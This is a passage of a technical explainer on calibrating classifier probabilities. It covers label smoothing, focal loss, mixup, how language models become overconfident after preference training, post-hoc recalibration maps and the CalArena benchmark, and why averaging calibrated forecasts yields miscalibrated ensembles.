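Label smoothing changes the training target for the correct class from 1 to 1 − α + α/K, and the target for each other class from 0 to α/K, where K is the number of classes. With α = 0.1 and ten classes, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log 91, or about 4.5, so the logits no longer need to grow without limit.

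If a class has true probability q, the smoothed loss is lowest when the network outputs (1 − α)q + α/K instead of q. In the example, the best output is 0.90 for a true probability of 0.99, and 0.64 for 0.7. Smoothing therefore makes the network underconfident when it would otherwise have been close to calibrated, or when α is too large for the overconfidence it has to offset.

Minderer and colleagues tested this by training one network design on ImageNet with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, some smoothing gave the lowest ECE, but the best amount depended on how badly they had corrupted the test images. After temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing was the best calibrated at every level of corruption. They concluded that smoothing only shifts confidence, and recommended training without it and fitting a temperature afterwards. In their main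 comparison, the only strongly underconfident model family was also the only one trained with label smoothing.

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each example by (1 − p_y)^γ, where p_y is the output for the correct class. With γ = 2, an example with p_y = 0.5 keeps a quarter of its loss, and one with p_y = 0.9 keeps only a hundredth. Training therefore does little to make confident, correct predictions more confident. But focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule, so minimizing it can produce underconfident outputs. With two classes, γ = 2 and a true probability of 0.9, the expected loss is lowest at an output of about 0.69. A network that memorizes its training labels may never become underconfident on that data, because the loss on each example keeps falling until p_y reaches 1. Underconfidence is more likely when the labels are truly uncertain and the training set is too large to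 memorize.

Mixup trains a network on blended images, which can make it underconfident. It adds a share λ of one training image to a share 1 − λ of another and blends their labels in the same proportions. If λ is 0.7, the targets for the two classes are 0.7 and 0.3. A network that could always identify the proportions could still give an unmixed photograph a confidence near 1, but in practice it may be unable to distinguish a clear image from a light blend. As an extreme case, suppose λ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the network can identify which class has the larger share but not how large that share is. The larger share averages 0.75, so the network learns to output 0.75 for that class. If it does the same for unmixed photographs and is right on 95% of them, its confidence is 20 percentage points too low.

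Xie and colleagues tried all three methods on the same network, a ResNet-50, and measured these ECEs:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.034 | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Label smoothing | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Focal loss | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Mixup | 0.017 | 0.054 | 0.033 |

Label smoothing helped most on CIFAR-100, where the original error was largest, and not at all on CIFAR-10. It probably overcorrected on CIFAR-10, where the network was already right about 95% of the time, but ECE doesn't measure the direction of the error. Focal loss had the lowest ECE on two of the three datasets but lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

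Mixup can also leave a network with a large calibration error. In *OA-CutMix* (2026), ResNets trained with mixup had an average ECE of 0.122. Those trained with CutMix, a related method that pastes a piece of one image into another, had an average of 0.091. Changing CutMix so that its blended labels better matched the content of the images reduced the error to 0.043, which suggests that part of it came from inaccurate labels rather than from blending itself.

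Applying the same amount of smoothing to every example lowers confidence everywhere, which helps where the network is overconfident but hurts where it is underconfident (Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge, 2026). *FedLAS* therefore adjusts the smoothing for each example during training, from zero to twice the usual amount.

### Language models used as classifiers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. If a prompt ends with a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D serve as class probabilities. The base model has learned only to predict text, using cross-entropy loss. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

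In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's answer probabilities were well calibrated before this later training and much less so afterwards. The finished model could still be fairly well calibrated. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave its answers to medical exam questions an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right. Only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right.

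Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change in six open models on MMLU, a test with four-option questions from 57 subjects. They tested each base model, then the finished version with the same plain prompt, and then the finished version in its usual chat format:

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, finished, plain prompt | ECE, finished, chat format |
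|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, the ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22, while accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. Most of the increase in ECE came from the later training, and only a small part came from the chat format. The comparison covers that training as a whole, so it can't isolate the effect of human preferences.

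Preference training plausibly makes models overconfident because it rewards them for always giving the more popular answer. Suppose people prefer answer A 70% of the time and answer B otherwise, and the model earns a reward of 1 for giving the preferred answer. If it answers A with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Cross-entropy loss would instead be lowest at p = 0.7. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the base model, which limits the shift towards p = 1 but doesn't remove the incentive. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite evidence that the reward models used in RLHF give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

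Instruction tuning doesn't always make calibration worse. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models at recognizing what a user wants. Five of the tuned models were worse calibrated than their base versions, but three were better, including two Qwen2.5 models whose ECE roughly halved. The test used 500 examples and took confidence from the probabilities of freely generated text, so its results aren't directly comparable with results for answer letters.

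Some trained models are so confident that their probabilities carry little information. In *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o gave a probability of exactly 1 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answers questions about images, had an average confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions but got only 55.6% right. Part of this overconfidence may come from how the study combined word probabilities over short answers. Whatever the cause, when every answer has nearly the same confidence, no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones.

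Fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause overconfidence even without preference training. After Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on difficult science questions, it was right 81% of the time with an ECE of 0.172. The remedies used for image networks help to some extent. Label smoothing lowered that ECE only to 0.152, and mixup lowered it to 0.105. For instruction tuning, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that label smoothing reduced the ECE for every combination of model and dataset, with little loss of accuracy.

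### When minimizing a loss gives calibration

Base language models and some vision models are fairly well calibrated without special treatment, although their outputs are surely far from the true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues offer an explanation in their 2023 paper on proper losses. A model can be calibrated without reaching the lowest possible loss, as long as no adjustment of its outputs alone would lower the loss further.

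A deep network can plausibly reach such a point, because a few extra layers are enough to make a simple adjustment. For instance, if dividing all logits by 2 would lower the loss, training should be able to find that improvement. The logistic regression described earlier can't do this because it can't fit the corrected curve. A decision tree can adjust its probabilities by changing the number it outputs at the end of each branch.

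This argument is informal, but Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of it for two classes. Suppose training minimizes the squared loss plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity, and any gradual adjustment of the outputs gives a model in the same family whose complexity is at most 1 higher. Then no such adjustment can lower the squared loss by more than λ, because the adjusted model would have a total below the minimum. By the earlier inequality linking that reduction to the smooth calibration error, the error is at most √λ, which is 0.01 when λ is 0.0001.

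The proof assumes that training minimizes the loss over the whole population. In 2025, Fujisawa and Futami replaced this with a finite training set and the usual L2 penalty, which penalizes the squared size of the learned function and is closely related to weight decay. For n training examples, their bound on the smooth calibration error for new data has three parts:

√(λ + optimization error) + 6 × complexity of the family + √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

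The optimization error is how far training stopped short of the minimum. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ, and its first part alone limits the error on the training set. The complexity measures how well the family can fit random labels, and it is the obstacle for large networks. If a family can fit any labels, its complexity is 0.5 and the middle part of the bound is 3. The bound is then uninformative, because the smooth calibration error can never exceed 1.

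Even for simple models, the guarantee is loose. Fujisawa and Futami calculate it for kernel methods, which predict from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. In their most favourable case, with a single input variable, the complexity term is still at least 0.12 for 10,000 examples. The assumption that adjusted models stay within the family fails for most of the kernels they study, and for those they prove a guarantee that tightens more slowly as the number of examples grows. Reducing λ doesn't solve the problem, because a weaker penalty lets the learned function grow, which increases the complexity term. The result is more useful for showing that regularization can produce calibration than for predicting the error of a particular network.

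The gap between training data and new data also explains much of the difference between generations of models. Guo and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 45,000 CIFAR images. A large network can memorize these images, and then no adjustment would lower its training loss, but dividing the logits by a suitable number would clearly lower its loss on new images. Many language models are trained on most of their pretraining text only once. Each example is new when its loss is computed, so the training loss is almost the same as the loss on new data, and Błasiok and colleagues expect such models to be calibrated.

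The BiT results don't necessarily contradict this. Models pretrained on 300 million images were no better calibrated than models pretrained on 1.3 million, but all of them were then trained on the same ImageNet photographs and compared after temperature scaling, which had already removed any general overconfidence. Fine-tuning probably matters for the same reason in medicine. A network pretrained on millions of photographs can still memorize a few hundred scans if it is fine-tuned on them for many passes, and become overconfident on new patients.

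## Recalibrating one trained model

Developers can often correct a network's probabilities without retraining it. They run the trained network on a calibration set of labelled cases that it did not train on, because overconfidence doesn't show on cases it has memorized. They then fit a function, or map, that turns the network's outputs into better probabilities, and apply the same map to the output for every new case. Guo and colleagues note that the held-out data used to tune the training settings can also serve as the calibration set.

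### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling puts a fitted temperature T into the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)).

At a temperature of 1, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At a temperature of 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Higher temperatures bring every probability closer to 1/K.

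The fitted temperature is the one with the lowest average log loss on the calibration set. Suppose every case in the set has the logits 4, 2 and 0, and that 70% of the cases belong to the first class, 30% to the second and none to the third:

| Temperature | Probabilities | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.743 |
| 1.49 | 0.752, 0.197, 0.051 | 0.687 |
| 1.77 | 0.701, 0.226, 0.073 | 0.695 |
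| 2 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.708 |

The best temperature is 1.49. It gives a confidence of 0.752, but only 70% of the predictions are right. A temperature of 1.77 would match the accuracy, but it would also put more probability on the third class, which never occurs. Temperature scaling can therefore make top-label calibration slightly worse while improving the probabilities as a whole. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) points out that a lower log loss doesn't guarantee a lower calibration error. Huang and colleagues argue that proper scores are the wrong thing to fit because they are prone to overfitting, though a single parameter leaves little room for that. Fitting to the binned ECE instead makes the result depend on the choice of bins.

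The temperature is easy to find because the log loss is convex in 1/T, so any local minimum is also the global one. Guo and colleagues needed about ten steps, but software can still fail to find it. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the original 2017 code often failed to converge and raised the average Brier score by 0.0112, while a working version lowered it by 0.0024. The 2017 team has since fixed the code.

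Dividing all logits by the same positive number, called the temperature, doesn't change their order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. With more than two classes, however, it can change how cases rank by confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and −10 give a confidence of 0.73, and logits of 2, 0 and 0 give 0.79. At a temperature of 2, the first confidence falls to 0.62 and the second to 0.58. A system that sends its least confident cases to a doctor could therefore send different ones after recalibration.

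### Maps for two classes

With two classes, the output is a single probability p for class 1, and most recalibration maps work on its log-odds, ℓ = log(p / (1 − p)). The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), turns log-odds back into a probability. Temperature scaling replaces p with σ(ℓ / T). This leaves an output of 0.5 unchanged at any temperature T, so it can't correct that output if only 30% of the cases that receive it belong to class 1.

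Platt scaling adds a shift:

σ(aℓ + b).

A shift of −0.85 in the log-odds moves a probability of 0.5 to 0.3. John Platt introduced the method in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw scores are not probabilities. The method is exactly right if the log-odds in each class follow a normal distribution and both distributions have the same spread. If the spreads differ, the correct map contains a squared term, so Berta and colleagues proposed quadratic scaling, σ(cℓ² + aℓ + b).

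Beta calibration treats the two ends of the scale separately:

σ(a log p − b log(1 − p) + c).

The first term matters most for outputs near 0 and the second for outputs near 1. If a equals b, the formula reduces to Platt scaling.

Two older methods, histogram binning and isotonic regression, assume no particular curve. Histogram binning sorts the calibration cases into bins by output and replaces each output with the frequency of class 1 in its bin. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the output rises, with the steps placed to minimize squared error on the calibration cases. Suppose five calibration cases have outputs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and labels of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third labels are in the wrong order, so the method averages them, and the new probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. If a later case with an output of 0.2 belongs to class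 1, its log loss is infinite because its new probability is 0.

Smoother versions include centred isotonic regression, which joins the middles of the steps with straight lines, and spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve with a penalty for bending.

### Maps for many classes

One way to handle more classes is to fit a two-class map for each class against all the others. The resulting probabilities usually don't add to one, so the software divides them by their sum. Huang and colleagues list this division among the common defects of recalibration methods because it can undo the calibration. If the separate maps give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the division turns a correct 0.6 into 0.5.

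Other maps adjust all logits together. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and shift, so class k gets the new logit a_k z_k + b_k. Matrix scaling lets every new logit depend on all the old ones:

new logits = Wz + b,

where W is a K × K matrix. It can learn, for instance, that a high score for "benign" should lower the probability of "infection" more than that of "cancer". The price is K(K + 1) parameters, which is 110 for ten classes, 10,100 for a hundred and about a million for a thousand. Dirichlet calibration uses the same formula on the logarithms of the probabilities, and penalizes large shifts and large entries off the diagonal of W.

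Structured matrix scaling, which Berta and colleagues released in 2025, tries to keep this flexibility without the overfitting. It first applies temperature scaling and then fits a matrix with 1 + v_k on the diagonal and entries M_jk elsewhere, along with a shift b_k for each class. If all the v, M and b are zero, only the temperature scaling remains. The fit minimizes

average log loss + λ_b (K^ρ / n^τ) ‖b‖ + λ_v (K^ρ / n^τ) ‖v‖ + λ_M ((K(K − 1))^ρ / n^τ) ‖M‖,

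where n is the number of calibration cases, ‖·‖ measures the size of a group of parameters, and the λs, ρ and τ are constants with preset values. Each penalty grows with the number of parameters in its group and shrinks as the calibration set grows. If all the constants were 1, then with 100 classes and 5,000 cases the weight would be 0.02 for the shifts and the diagonal, and 1.98 for the other entries. With ten classes it would be 0.002 and 0.018. The map therefore stays close to temperature scaling when data are scarce, and uses the full matrix when the data can support it.

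The penalties make a large difference. For five networks trained on CIFAR-100, plain matrix scaling raised the log loss by between 8 and 38, and Dirichlet calibration also raised it every time, while structured matrix scaling always lowered it. However, structured matrix scaling was often only slightly better than temperature scaling. For the 110-layer ResNet, it lowered the log loss by 0.608, compared with 0.602 for a single temperature. The difference was larger for the old five-layer LeNet, where the reductions were 0.273 and 0.134.

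### Which maps work best

In 2017, Guo and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling was enough to calibrate networks on most datasets. For the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, it cut the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. Vector scaling did equally well, and its fitted multipliers were nearly identical, so it was almost the same map as temperature scaling. Histogram binning reduced the ECE to 0.027 and isotonic regression to 0.050, while matrix scaling raised it to 0.255. Guo and colleagues inferred that simple maps correct miscalibration best, and expected any map with tens of thousands of parameters to overfit a small calibration set, even with regularization.

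CalArena, the 2026 benchmark, tests this on a much larger scale. Its 1,791 listed experiments, each pairing one model with one dataset, form seven benchmarks. Four cover tabular data, two cover image tasks with between a few and 200 classes, and one covers ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Berta and colleagues scored each map by how much it lowered a proper score, mainly the Brier score, on test data. No map of the outputs can reduce the refinement error, so any improvement must come from better calibration. The score also penalizes maps that discard useful distinctions.

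Which recalibration method performs best depends on the score used. On the largest two-class benchmark, histogram binning with equal-mass bins reduced the ECE the most, by an average of 0.024, but it also had the worst Brier score, worse than no recalibration.

Berta and colleagues ranked the methods by the share of alternatives each one beat, counting the uncalibrated model as an alternative. With two classes, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on the log-odds and beta calibration ranked highest, followed by spline calibration. The gains depended on the models. On the two tabular benchmarks, the best average improvements in Brier score were only 0.0036 and 0.0025, smaller than their margins of error. On 13 image experiments, eight of them with breast ultrasound and chest X-rays, Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.034.

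With more classes, structured matrix scaling was the overall winner, ahead of its simpler vector version and ordinary vector scaling. Here are the average changes for the image models. Positive numbers are improvements, and a dash means that the map had too many parameters to fit:

| Map | Brier score, 6 datasets | ECE, 6 datasets | Accuracy, 6 datasets (points) | Brier score, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
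| Structured matrix scaling | 0.052 | 0.089 | 0.8 | – |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.048 | 0.088 | 0.5 | 0.0033 |
| Vector scaling | 0.048 | 0.085 | 0.6 | 0.0000 |
| Isotonic regression, per class | 0.042 | 0.073 | 0.2 | −0.015 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.0032 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 0.041 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.0042 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.001 | 0.031 | −1.3 | – |
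| Histogram binning, equal mass | −0.051 | 0.067 | −10.9 | −0.65 |
| Matrix scaling | −0.101 | −0.042 | −4.4 | – |

Ensemble temperature scaling recalibrates a single model, despite its name. It takes a weighted average of the temperature-scaled probability, the original probability and 1/K. On ImageNet, it beat nearly every rival method on all eight models. But ordinary temperature scaling lowered the log loss more, by 0.040 compared with 0.026, so which method is better depends on the score used.

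Equal-mass histogram binning lowered the ImageNet models' accuracy by 74 percentage points. CalArena used ten bins for each class, so each bin held a tenth of all cases. Only about one case in a thousand belongs to a given class, so the frequency of that class in any bin can't be much above 1%. When a photograph falls in the top bin for several classes, those classes all get nearly the same probability, and the network's ranking of them is lost.

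The 2017 conclusion holds up well for the measure that Guo and colleagues used. On the six image datasets, a single temperature reduced the top-label ECE by 0.086, and the best map reduced it by 0.089. The two differ more in the Brier score, which covers the probabilities of all classes. Someone who only needs to know how far to trust the predicted class can reasonably use temperature scaling, but a screening programme that acts on a small probability of cancer has more to gain from a richer map. The prediction about large maps now looks too pessimistic, since structured matrix scaling fits 40,200 parameters for one of the six datasets, which has 200 kinds of birds.

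CalArena's ranking warrants some caution. It comes from the team that invented quadratic and structured scaling, though they have published all the data and code. They ran every method with preset constants, and some competing methods might do better with tuning. The image benchmarks are also small. On the multiclass tabular benchmark with the most advanced models, no map improved the average Brier score by more than 0.0003, so a good model may not need recalibration.

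### No new information

A recalibration map that uses only the network's outputs can't separate patients with the same output. At most, it can preserve the existing distinctions, as temperature scaling does by always keeping different outputs different. Histogram binning and isotonic regression map some different outputs to the same value, so they can lose information.

Accuracy can still rise, as it did with structured matrix scaling. Suppose a network gives "benign" 0.5 and "cancer" 0.4 for a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. A map that learns this will change the prediction from benign to cancer, using only information already in the network's output.

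Recalibrating from logits instead of probabilities adds very little. The softmax discards only the logits' common level, so logits of 4, 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 14, 12 and 10. In CalArena's image experiments, maps fitted on raw logits were never significantly better than maps fitted on probabilities. For vector scaling on ImageNet they were much worse, probably because the common level is noise that the map then fits.

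Some newer methods choose a separate temperature for each case. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* sets it from the margin between logits, which is still part of the output. Other methods that the paper reviews raise the temperature for cases far from the rest of the data. This distance adds new information, so these methods can distinguish between patients with equal outputs.

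### How many calibration cases are enough

Calibration maps with fewer parameters need fewer calibration cases. With 250 cases and ten equal-mass bins, histogram binning estimates each bin's frequency from 25 cases. If the true frequency is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.09. Temperature scaling uses all 250 cases to estimate a single parameter, the temperature.

Even so, temperature scaling works less well with small calibration sets. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) refitted the temperature of an image network on progressively smaller subsets of a CIFAR-10 calibration set. The ECE on test images rose from 0.011 with 5,000 calibration images to 0.024 with 250. Temperature scaling was still the least sensitive to calibration set size of the three methods compared.

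Well-constrained maps can also work with less data. *Instance-Wise Monotonic Calibration by Constrained Transformation* (2025) tested maps constrained to preserve the order of the classes. With a tenth of the usual calibration set, their ECE did not rise significantly on ImageNet and varied by less than 30% on CIFAR-100.

*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) studied networks that classify every pixel of street scenes and brain scans, and found stable results with about 50 held-out images. The number of images can understate the amount of data, because each image contains thousands of labelled pixels. But pixels from one image resemble each other, so they provide far less information than the same number of independent cases.

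### Wrong and disputed labels

Wrong labels in the calibration set make a good network look overconfident. Suppose 90% of a network's predictions in a nine-class problem are right, but 20% of the labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other eight classes. Then only 72% of the predictions match the labels, and temperature scaling lowers the confidence towards 72%.

In a doctoral thesis, *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) measured the harm from recalibrating with wrong labels on nine networks for chest X-rays, skin lesions and colon tissue. When 20% of the labels were wrong, temperature scaling raised the ECE of eight of the nine. For a ResNet-50 on skin lesions, the ECE rose from 0.017 to 0.165, whereas correct labels would have lowered it to 0.006. Recalibrating with wrong labels can still help a network that starts out very overconfident. In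 a further experiment, where the training labels also contained errors, recalibration at the same error rate lowered the ECE of chest X-ray networks from 0.214 to 0.098. Correct labels would have lowered it to 0.033.

If the label error rate is known, Penso's method calculates the true accuracy in each bin from the observed accuracy, then chooses the temperature that brings confidence closest to it. This gave the nine networks ECEs between 0.012 and 0.026, about as good as with correct labels for most of them. The method needs a good estimate of the error rate, and the estimate was poor for a chest X-ray dataset where most images showed no disease. With 5% of the labels wrong, the ECE on that dataset was 0.129 with the correction and 0.057 without it.

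Hanada and Futami correct the labels themselves. For the doctor in the earlier example, who marks 5% of healthy patients as ill and recognizes 90% of ill ones, the label "ill" becomes 1.12 instead of 1, and "healthy" becomes −0.06 instead of 0. These values match the true labels on average, and one can fit a temperature or a Platt map to them in the usual way. The guarantee covers only the log loss, so the ECE may not improve.

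When nobody knows the error rate, one can give less weight to labels that strongly contradict the model. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCal*, tried this with isotonic regression on small tabular datasets, using random forests whose training labels were also partly wrong. Here is the log loss on correctly labelled test cases:

| Wrong labels | No recalibration | Isotonic regression | With reduced weights |
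|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.298 | 0.243 | 0.223 |
| 20% | 0.381 | 0.347 | 0.279 |
| 30% | 0.479 | 0.485 | 0.432 |
| 40% | 0.594 | 0.620 | 0.700 |

The reduced weights helped when up to 30% of the labels were wrong. At 40%, both methods did more harm than good. The idea also seems risky for an overconfident neural network, because a confident mistake by the network looks exactly like a wrong label. Giving such cases less weight would hide the overconfidence that recalibration should correct.

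Sometimes there is no single correct label. If six out of ten doctors see a tumour in a scan and four don't, a majority vote records a tumour but not the disagreement. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted on such single labels with temperatures fitted on the full distribution of human answers. For photographs, where people mostly agreed, the second temperature was about 1.3 times as high, and using it improved the Brier score against the human answers by only 0.002 to 0.003. For questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it was roughly two to three and a half times as high, and the improvement was 0.045 to 0.134. The comparison probably overstates the effect, because Dogah fitted the second temperature to the Brier score, on the other half of the test data. The right temperature depends on whether the probability should predict the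 majority's verdict or the share of experts who would agree with it.

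## Why an average of calibrated probabilities is not calibrated

Averaging the probabilities of several perfectly recalibrated models usually gives a miscalibrated result. If two models both output 0.8 from different evidence, their agreement can make the event more than 80% likely, but the average is still 0.8.

### Two models with different evidence

Suppose half of all patients have a disease. Model A receives the result of one test and model B the result of another. Each test is right for 80% of patients, and the tests err independently. Each model outputs a disease probability of 0.8 after a positive result and 0.2 after a negative one. Both models are calibrated, because on each test, 80% of patients with a positive result and 20% of those with a negative result are ill.

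Among 1,000 patients, both tests are positive for 320 of the 500 ill patients (64%) and 20 of the 500 healthy ones (4%). So when both models output 0.8, 320 out of 340 patients are ill:

| Outputs of A and B | Patients | Average | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0.8 | 340 | 0.8 | 94.1% |
| One 0.8, the other 0.2 | 320 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Both 0.2 | 340 | 0.2 | 5.9% |

The averaged probability is off by 0.141 for the 68% of patients on whom the models agree, and correct for the rest. The average therefore has an ECE of 0.096, although each model has an ECE of zero.

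A positive test multiplies the odds of illness by four, so it turns even odds into 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. Two independent positive tests multiply the odds by 16, which turns even odds into 16 to 1, or 0.941. Averaging the two tests' probabilities gives only 0.8, because an average never exceeds its largest input.

### How much the models share

If model B simply copies model A, its output adds no evidence. The correct probability when both output 0.8 is then 0.8, and the average is calibrated. There are also cases in between, and one beyond independence, in which the two models are never wrong about the same patient:

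| Relation between A and B | Share of patients on whom they agree | Correct probability when both output 0.8 | ECE of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong together | 60% | 1.00 | 0.120 |
| Independent errors | 68% | 0.941 | 0.096 |
| B copies A for a random half of patients | 84% | 0.857 | 0.048 |
| B always copies A | 100% | 0.80 | 0 |

The two outputs for a single patient don't show which of these situations applies, so no fixed formula based on them alone is right for all of them. The rate at which A and B agree over many patients does show it. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and since they are equally accurate, each is right in half of those cases. If they agree on a share *a* of patients, the correct probability when both output 0.8 is 0.5 + 0.3/*a*. This calculation relies on the symmetry of the example. For real models, the correct probability has to be estimated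 from labelled cases.

Shared evidence can be harder to trace when forecasters receive it through other people. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) describes two experts who rely on reports from calibrated interns before a decision maker averages the experts' predictions. Suppose three interns each have an independent test like the ones above. One expert hears from the first and second interns, the other from the second and third, and both combine the results correctly. If both experts say 0.941, all three tests were positive and the correct probability is 0.985. If they had relied on four separate interns and made the same predictions, it would be 0.996.

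If both experts say 0.5, the shared intern's test disagreed with both of the others. The correct probability is then 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the shared test's result, but the decision maker can't tell which from two reports of 0.5. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, therefore say that the theoretical ideal is to combine the underlying information, not the forecasts, but that this is rarely possible in practice. They quote earlier work that attributes the difficulty to the amount of data, company confidentiality and experts' inability to identify what their opinions are based on.

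Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, note that forecasters usually work with overlapping information and similar methods, so their errors rarely cancel. Averaging such forecasts therefore improves them less, though the average also needs less correction.

### The general theorem

The two-test example illustrates a general result. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two distinct forecasts have positive weight. Forecasts are distinct if they differ in some fraction of cases. Changing the weights therefore doesn't help, unless one forecast gets all the weight. They also showed that the average lacks sharpness, meaning that its probabilities are less extreme than the evidence justifies.

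Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, had already shown that a linear combination of well-calibrated distributions can only reduce calibration. The result concerns probability distributions that experts give when estimating a number, such as a temperature.

Gneiting and Ranjan later found a short proof that also gives the direction of the error. It uses the probability that each day's forecast gave to temperatures no higher than the one that occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. For an average of several calibrated forecasts, each day's value is the average of the members' values. Its variance is below 1/12 unless the members' values are perfectly correlated. With two equally weighted members and a correlation of 0.5, for example, it is 1/16. The actual temperatures therefore fall near the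 middle of the combined distribution too often, so the distribution is too wide.

### A proof for two classes

With two classes, there is an even shorter proof that also measures the effect. It uses a score from Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*:

D(p) = average of [(y − p)² − p(1 − p)],

where p is the predicted probability of class 1 and y is 1 or 0. The first part is the Brier score, and the second is the Brier score that the model would get if its probabilities were correct.

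D is zero for a calibrated model because, by the earlier formula, a correct probability p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p).

Since y² = y, the expression in square brackets multiplies out to

y − 2yp − p + 2p².

Now replace p with a weighted average of several models' outputs, p̄ = w_1 p_1 + … + w_M p_M, where the weights add to one. The terms without a square simply become the weighted averages of the members' terms. The squared term becomes smaller, because the square of an average is below the average of the squares whenever the members differ:

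p̄² = Σ_i w_i p_i² − ½ Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j (p_i − p_j)².

Doubling this and putting it back into D gives Rahaman and Thiery's identity:

D(p̄) = Σ_i w_i D(p_i) − Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j × average of (p_i − p_j)².

If all the members are calibrated, the first sum is zero. The double sum is positive if two members with positive weight differ in a nonzero fraction of cases. D(p̄) is then negative, so the average can't be calibrated.

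In the two-test example, the outputs differ by 0.6 for 32% of patients, so the average squared difference is 0.1152. Each weight is one half, and the double sum counts the pair twice (A with B and B with A), so D falls by 2 × ¼ × 0.1152 = 0.0576. A direct calculation gives the same result, since the average has a Brier score of 0.1312, which is 0.0576 below the 0.1888 it would have if its probabilities were correct.

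A negative D means that the confidence is too low on balance. D is the average of (C − p)(1 − 2p), where C is the true frequency of class 1 among cases with output p. An output of 0.8 therefore contributes a negative amount if the true frequency is 0.941 and a positive amount if it is 0.7.

A score of zero does not prove that a model is calibrated. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, and errors at an output of 0.5 don't count, because 1 − 2p is then zero. A model that outputs 0.5 for every patient has D = 0 even if only 10% are ill.

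### Worse calibrated, but a better score

The average in the example is worse calibrated than its members but has a better Brier score. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that both effects come from disagreement among the members, defined as half the double sum in the identity, here 0.0288. Averaging lowers the actual Brier score by that amount, from 0.16 to 0.1312, and raises the Brier score that the probabilities imply by the same amount, from 0.16 to 0.1888. With calibrated members, the gap between the two scores is therefore twice the disagreement. Krüger proves this for a family of proper scores that includes the Brier score for any number of classes.

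Averaging also can't make the log loss worse than the members' mean log loss, although the log loss is not in that family. *JUCAL* (2026) derives this from Jensen's inequality, because the negative logarithm of an average is never above the average of the negative logarithms. In the example, the log loss falls from 0.500 to 0.429. Both results are relative to the members' mean score, so a single good model can still score better than its average with a poor one.

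The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, so the average can have a better Brier score than either model and still be less calibrated. Each model alone has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement error of 0.16. The average has a calibration error of 0.0136, but its refinement error is only 0.1176 because it separates patients with two positive tests from those with only one. Replacing 0.8 with 0.941 and 0.2 with 0.059 would remove the calibration error and keep the better separation.

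### More than two classes

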